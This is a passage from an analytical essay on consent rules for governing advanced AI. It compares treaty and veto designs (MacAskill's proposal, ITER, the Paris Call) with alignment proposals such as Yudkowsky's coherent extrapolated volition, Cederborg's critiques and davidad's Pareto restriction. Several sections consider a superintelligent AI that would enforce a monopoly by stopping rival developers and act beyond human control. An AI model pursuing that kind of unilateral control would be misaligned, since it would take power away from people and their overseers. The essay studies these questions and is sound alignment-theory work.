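The argument for broader consent is that a vote among nine allies cannot bind China, which has to be restrained. Under MacAskill's proposal, countries that stop training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all trade in AI. The United States and the European Community put similar pressure on reluctant countries when the two left the GATT for the WTO. It worked on countries that needed access to American and European markets, but China is much better placed to refuse.

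China could join later and buy shares, but it could never block a decision alone. Research by Daßler and colleagues suggests that a state in that position would at least want a right to leave, which most organisations with weighted voting provide. The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause.

Rivals have instead accepted unanimity on major decisions in ITER, the project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays the most and has about 45% of the votes, but Forethought notes that the budget, the choice of director-general, the admission of new members and any change in cost-sharing need unanimity. ITER has kept all seven members, even after Russia invaded Ukraine. It is also many years late, although faulty parts and the pandemic explain some of the delay. The members could tolerate the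 wait because none of them expected the reactor to give it a military lead.

| Body or proposal | Who can block a major decision alone | Who else can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, on punishing violators | Nobody | Enough Council members to deny it a majority |
| Gromyko's counterproposal | Any of the five permanent members | Enough Council members to deny it a majority |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | The United States | The European members together, on some matters for only 60 days |
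| "Intelsat for AGI" | The United States | Any four of the other eight founders |
| ITER, on its budget and membership | Any of the seven members | Not needed |

The UN has kept broad participation in its AI work by asking little of its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can oblige a state to do anything. Even so, the consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, but no member of the Assembly has a veto, so it passed with 117 votes.

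Governments have found it harder to agree on binding rules. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, in consensus-based meetings under a 1980 arms convention. Those meetings had produced no treaty by December 2024, when the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold its own consultations. Russia, one of the three, could have blocked such a decision in the consensus meetings. As with Uniting for Peace, the majority could hold talks over Russia's objection but could not make it comply.

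### The Paris Call

Other governments have gone ahead with whoever is willing. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

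The Paris Call most resembles a plurilateral agreement, such as the one on electronic commerce that 66 WTO members decided to apply among themselves, because it commits only those that join. It did not need to be added to an existing organisation's rules, so India or the United States could not block it. As a result, it also has no staff, disputes procedure or sanctions to draw on.

Whether a partial agreement works depends on how much outsiders can undo. Signatories that warn each other about a dangerous fault benefit even if nobody else takes part. A promise to delay a risky model would be more like a promise to catch fewer fish, since a company outside the agreement could release a similar model and take the customers.

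## How far does the record apply to an AI that may act only with everyone's agreement?

The Paris Call leaves decisions about AI to the governments and companies that signed it. Some researchers have instead proposed building the need for agreement into the AI itself. A system far more capable than people would act only where their wishes agree, or only where nobody would lose. Nobody has built such a system, so the closest evidence on how one might behave is the history of parliaments and international organisations, although the AI would differ from them in important ways.

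### Acting where wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is to take box A but his "volition" is to have the box with the diamond. The AI would model the mind of every living person and work out what each would choose with better information, more time to think and the chance to mature alongside other people. It would then act where these improved wishes agreed.

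This is not a strict unanimity rule. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Blocking an action by the AI would be easier than approving it, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not urge cheesecake on anyone, but it might stop people from destroying it. So a determined minority could often stop the AI, but a single objector usually could not.

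Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky partly changed his mind. If people also had to compromise when rewriting the AI's rules, they might never escape the programmers' first version, so he now wanted to let a strong enough agreement replace the rules entirely. This would protect minorities less, and he conceded that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by writing in a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. As a possible safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

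### Acting where nobody loses

A version from 2016 gives each person an imaginary delegate who represents their improved wishes perfectly. The delegates bargain over what the AI should do as if a lottery would otherwise pick one of them to decide alone. The lottery gives small groups some influence, because even a large majority could lose it to one of their members.

Thomas Cederborg, who writes on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, shows in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the procedure gives the most influence to whoever most wants to hurt other people. Suppose that 99 people in 100 would create a world worth 1 to each of them, while the hundredth would create a hell worth −100 to each of the others. For each of the 99, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. A world worth 0 to them would be slightly better, so the hundredth person can demand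 almost everything in return for not choosing hell. Yudkowsky accepted the point in 2023 and called it reason enough to drop the lottery as the starting point.

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, suggested a narrower rule, under which the delegates could choose only among options that left everyone at least as well off as if no superintelligence existed. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. The lottery would then affect only which Pareto improvement the AI chose, and the rule would exclude hell because its victims would be worse off. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad asked how an AI could help end the period of acute risk without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo, and this rule suits that question.

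| Proposal | How the AI finds agreement | What one objector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition, 2004 | It models each person's mind and weighs wishes by their strength and clarity | Very little alone |
| Version with delegates, 2016 | It infers a delegate for each person, and the delegates bargain | Win concessions by sincerely wanting to harm others |
| davidad's restriction | The delegates bargain only over options that leave nobody worse off than without superintelligence | Block any option that leaves the objector worse off |

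Only davidad's restriction comes close to the kind of unanimity rule the Sejm used. Under all three proposals the AI infers agreement, and nobody votes or has to give consent. The AI could count a person as agreeing even if they complained about it every day. Yudkowsky thought that people should not treat each other this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, that settles it, because humans are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering for their own good. He expected an AI to guess better. In 1793 the marshal at Grodno ruled that silent deputies had consented to the partition, which shows how convenient inferred consent can be for whoever infers it.

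### Sorting the findings

The table shows which findings from the older institutions would apply to such an AI.

| Finding | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| The default outcome determines who gains | Yes |
| Those who write the rules keep lasting influence | Yes |
| Those whom the rule frustrates act outside it | Yes, unless the AI can stop them |
| Large groups rarely agree | If some people object to every option and the AI counts their objections |
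| Outsiders buy or frighten a veto holder | If the AI relies on what people say, or if someone can change what they want |
| Holdouts exaggerate their objections to win concessions | If the AI relies on what people say |
| Outvoted members refuse to carry out decisions | No |
| Pressure on objectors produces agreement | No, under davidad's restriction |
| Members switch to majority voting in an emergency | No, unless the designers allow it |

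### Eight billion possible objections

Governments usually negotiate over one draft or a few, but an AI could examine millions of plans and so might find one that nobody opposes. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a plan, the chance that nobody would object would be about 0.03%. If objections to each plan were independent of objections to the others, a search through 10,000 plans would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one that nobody opposed.

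The AI could also compensate people who would otherwise lose. Wicksell's argument about sharing the cost of a bridge applies here, with a much larger surplus to share. Suppose that nine heretics and one fanatic have a machine that can make twenty cakes. The fanatic gains 1 from each cake he gets and loses 1 from each cake a heretic gets. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 2 (11 − 9) and each heretic gains 1. The division is unfair, but everyone is better off than with no cakes.

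According to *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a coalition can reach such bargains at scale only if its members understand how the world works and what their own interests are, bargain efficiently, and have trustworthy assurance that the others will keep their side. Governments often lack such assurance, as the other EU leaders found when Hungary blocked the loan it had agreed to let through. An AI that carried out the bargain itself could provide that assurance.

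Neither searching for an acceptable plan nor compensating objectors works if one person objects to every plan. In a reply to davidad, Cederborg argued that some people would object to every plan because they regard punishing heretics as a moral duty, and so would find any AI that let heretics escape unacceptable.

Suppose Bob holds this view and Dave is the heretic. Bob would rather have no superintelligence than one that could punish Dave and doesn't. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave is worse off than without it, and if it spares him, the outcome is worse by Bob's standards. Offering Bob cake doesn't help, because he objects to an immoral AI deciding the world's future, not to his share of the benefits. He would object even to an AI that did nothing, because it would have chosen to spare Dave. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) generalises this to any large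 group of people. Whatever a powerful AI does, including nothing, somebody will be worse off by their own standards, so davidad's list of permitted options is always empty.

The most common reply on the forum is that Bob would change his mind. His delegate represents what he would want if he knew more and had thought longer, and one commenter guessed that nobody would still support eternal torture after such reflection. That may be right about most fanatics, but a unanimity rule fails if even one fanatic remains among eight billion people. Designers could choose a form of reflection that reliably made Bob agreeable, but then they would be deciding the result themselves.

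Another reply is that the AI could act less directly, by creating a successor that was unable to punish anyone, or many modest AIs that each improved the world without controlling its future. But Bob could see building these as just another way of sparing Dave.

A third reply is to compare each plan with what would happen if the AI already existed and did nothing, instead of with a world without superintelligence. Bob's objection to the AI's existence would then apply equally to both sides and cancel out. This answers Bob, but someone else might think that an AI that never acts is not in charge of anything, and so object only once it acts. Such a person is conceivable but seems unlikely. It is also unclear how many people would prefer no AI to one that cured their children but failed to punish a stranger.

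Ignoring hostile wishes would remove many of these cases, but not all. Suppose a ruined Egyptian temple was built with stones from an older temple. One admirer of ancient Egypt wants the later temple restored, and another wants the older one. Each thinks an AI that could restore the right temple but didn't would be wicked, and would rather have no AI than a wicked one. Neither wants to hurt anybody, but no use of the stones would satisfy both.

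The argument is sound if the AI counts every kind of moral disapproval as a loss to the person who feels it. Economists rarely do this. When they call a tax reform a Pareto improvement, they usually mean that nobody's own income or consumption falls, and they ignore a citizen who is upset that people she considers immoral will also pay less tax. An AI that did the same could find many permitted options, but someone would have to decide which objections counted. The Luxembourg compromise likewise did not settle who decides which national interests are vital.

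Cederborg's own suggestion, in the earlier post, is to give each person special control over wishes that concern them. The AI would consider a wish about Steve only if it expressed concern for Steve's welfare or if Steve approved. Bob's wish to see Dave punished would count only if Dave agreed. This protects individuals as a veto is meant to, without letting each person block everything, so it is closer to a bill of rights than to the liberum veto. It would not settle the quarrel over the temple, because it covers only wishes about people.

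### Can anyone buy an inferred value?

An envoy in Warsaw could pay a deputy to object. Such a bribe would achieve nothing if an AI accurately modelled what people want, because someone who takes money to say no still wants what they wanted before. Threats would fail for the same reason. A government may get a dissident to sign a statement by threatening their family, but the AI would go by what the dissident would choose freely. Bluffing to get a better deal would fail too.

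This protection disappears if the designers require people's actual consent, for example through a worldwide ballot. With eight billion veto holders, a hostile government could bribe or frighten whoever was easiest to reach, and it would have far more candidates than Russia had in the Sejm. Actual consent still has an advantage, because people can check whether anyone asked them but can't check a model of their own improved wishes.

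Inferring people's wishes also leaves other ways to manipulate the AI. A government that controls schools and news can shape its citizens' values over many years, and the AI would start from those values. Reflection might undo beliefs that rest on false claims, such as a lie about a neighbouring people, but it is less likely to undo a loyalty or a taste that rests on no factual claim. The version with delegates and a lottery would be especially vulnerable, because it would reward a movement for teaching its children to hate sincerely. If the AI inferred wishes from speech and behaviour instead of from detailed knowledge of the brain, people could also mislead it by acting more aggrieved than they were.

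The few people around the AI would be the easiest targets. The Last Judge could veto the whole project, so bribing or frightening one person could stop it. Yudkowsky limited the damage by giving programmers and judges only the power to stop the AI, which keeps a corrupt judge from seizing the future. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. But the power to stop things was all that Russia and Prussia needed in Poland-Lithuania, and a rival developer might likewise gain if the AI never started.

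### The baseline and the cost of waiting

Under davidad's restriction, the default is a prediction of how each person's life would go without superintelligence. Nobody can observe that future, so the AI, or whoever builds its forecasting method, has to estimate it. A higher estimate of the danger in that future lets the AI impose larger losses in exchange for removing it. Suppose a woman's future would be worth 100 to her, but without superintelligence there is a 20% chance that a war or pandemic would reduce it to zero. Her baseline is then 80. If the AI removed the danger, it could impose losses of up to 20 on her without leaving her worse off than the baseline. If the estimated danger were 60%, it could impose losses of up to 60.

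A bleak forecast therefore weakens everyone's protection. The United States and the European Community had to leave the old GATT to make refusal worse for reluctant countries. An AI could weaken people's protection without worsening their prospects if its forecast were mistakenly bleak.

The baseline also protects whoever is doing well now. A dictator who expects to stay in power without superintelligence would be worse off if the AI freed his political prisoners, so the AI could free them only by giving him something he valued as much. Britain came close to following such a rule when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Parliament granted the slave owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved people nothing. The rule would have made abolition possible, but it would have treated the owners' gains from slavery as theirs to keep.

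Yudkowsky raised a related worry when he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, and even many opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expected any good future to contain something that would shock people today. A rule that let them veto whatever shocked them could therefore block moral progress as well as disasters.

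The designers may nevertheless want the AI to do nothing when people disagree. If people's wishes proved too confused to extrapolate, Yudkowsky's AI would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down in a controlled way. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning supports such caution, because a mistake by a superintelligent AI could be ruinous and irreversible. The Sejm existed to pass laws, so it failed when a law was blocked, but a blocked AI that leaves the world as it would have been may be doing what its designers intended.

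Waiting for agreement could still let many people die. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths but went a year without an agreed plan, about six million people would die whom it could have saved. Under the rule, these deaths would not count as a loss, because none of those people would be worse off than without superintelligence.

Blocking the AI would also leave its builders, and perhaps their competitors, knowing how to make another. The default would then be whatever they did next, not a return to a world without superintelligence.

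### Who builds the AI that doesn't wait?

A consent rule binds only the AI that has it. While that AI waited for agreement, a company or government could build another without the rule, much as NATO intervened in Kosovo without the Security Council's approval. The restricted AI could prevent this only if its builders finished first and its rule allowed it to stop others.

Whether the AI could stop a rival from building superintelligence would depend on how the baseline is worded. If the comparison is with a world where nobody has superintelligence, stopping the rival takes nothing from it that it would have had. If the comparison is with a world where only this AI is missing, the rival might have succeeded, so stopping it would leave its owners worse off and the rule would forbid it. Davidad's wording uses the first baseline, so although the rule sounds restrained, it would let the AI enforce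 a monopoly over the objections of everyone who wanted to compete with it.

Before anyone finished building the AI, governments would compare an agreement on it with their other options. A commenter on Cederborg's earlier post argues that any plan has to appeal to powerful states more than acting without a deal, and doubts that Russia or China would accept the version with delegates. The Baruch Plan failed partly because Stalin preferred to build his own bomb.

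A believable consent rule might still make agreement easier. A government that expects a rival's AI to control the world has a reason to attack before the rival finishes it. That reason would be weaker if the AI could never leave the government's people worse off. The rule would then serve as insurance, as a veto does for weak states in the model of Daßler and colleagues. But the government would need to be able to check that the AI really had the rule, and inspection was already an obstacle to agreement in 1946.

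Yudkowsky tried to design an AI that rivals would have no reason to fight over. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a mistake, and asked what advice they would give an American atheist building the same kind of AI. They couldn't expect him to obey the Qur'an, so the most they could ask was that he include the whole world and trust what people would want on reflection. He would give them the same advice. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether two such careful projects would have anything left to fight over. The argument also depends on each side caring more about avoiding its own errors than about winning, which was not true of the Cold War governments that negotiated over the Baruch Plan.

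If several powerful AIs existed, they might bargain with one another instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, is working on what it calls safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the way the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two AIs might agree to settle a dispute with a simulated battle if talks failed, with the same odds as a real one. Neither would gain bargaining power, and both would avoid the destruction. Even changes that benefit everyone may not be adopted, because AIs or the people directing them could lock themselves into commitments that rule such changes out.

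### Reasons for unanimity that disappear

A superintelligent AI would carry out its own decisions and would hardly need the losers' cooperation. Maggi and Morelli's reason for unanimity, that nobody can make an outvoted government obey, would then no longer apply. But the Polish nobles' argument for a veto would be stronger, because people harmed by a superintelligent AI probably could not rebel against it, whereas Hungary and Japan could defy votes that went against them.

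An AI under davidad's restriction also could not use the kind of pressure that ended holdouts such as Rhode Island's. It could not threaten to leave an objector worse off than the baseline, so it would have to find better offers. Agreement might therefore be rarer, but it would be better evidence that everyone gained.

### A rule with no way out

All the older institutions had some way to act despite a veto, such as the Sejm's confederations or the EU's emergency clause. Designers could build an AI with no such exception. Nobody could use a false emergency to get round the rule, but the AI also could not respond to a real emergency if even one person objected, however many lives were at stake.

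A strict rule would also be hard to correct. Yudkowsky considered starting by giving every person control over their own part of the future, but decided against it. He argued that a collective decision could later hand control to individuals, but individuals who each held a veto could never collectively change the rules, so the programmers would have to get them right on the first attempt. The American states got around a similar problem in 1788 by forming their new union without the states that objected. People could not do this if a superintelligent AI enforced the old rule.
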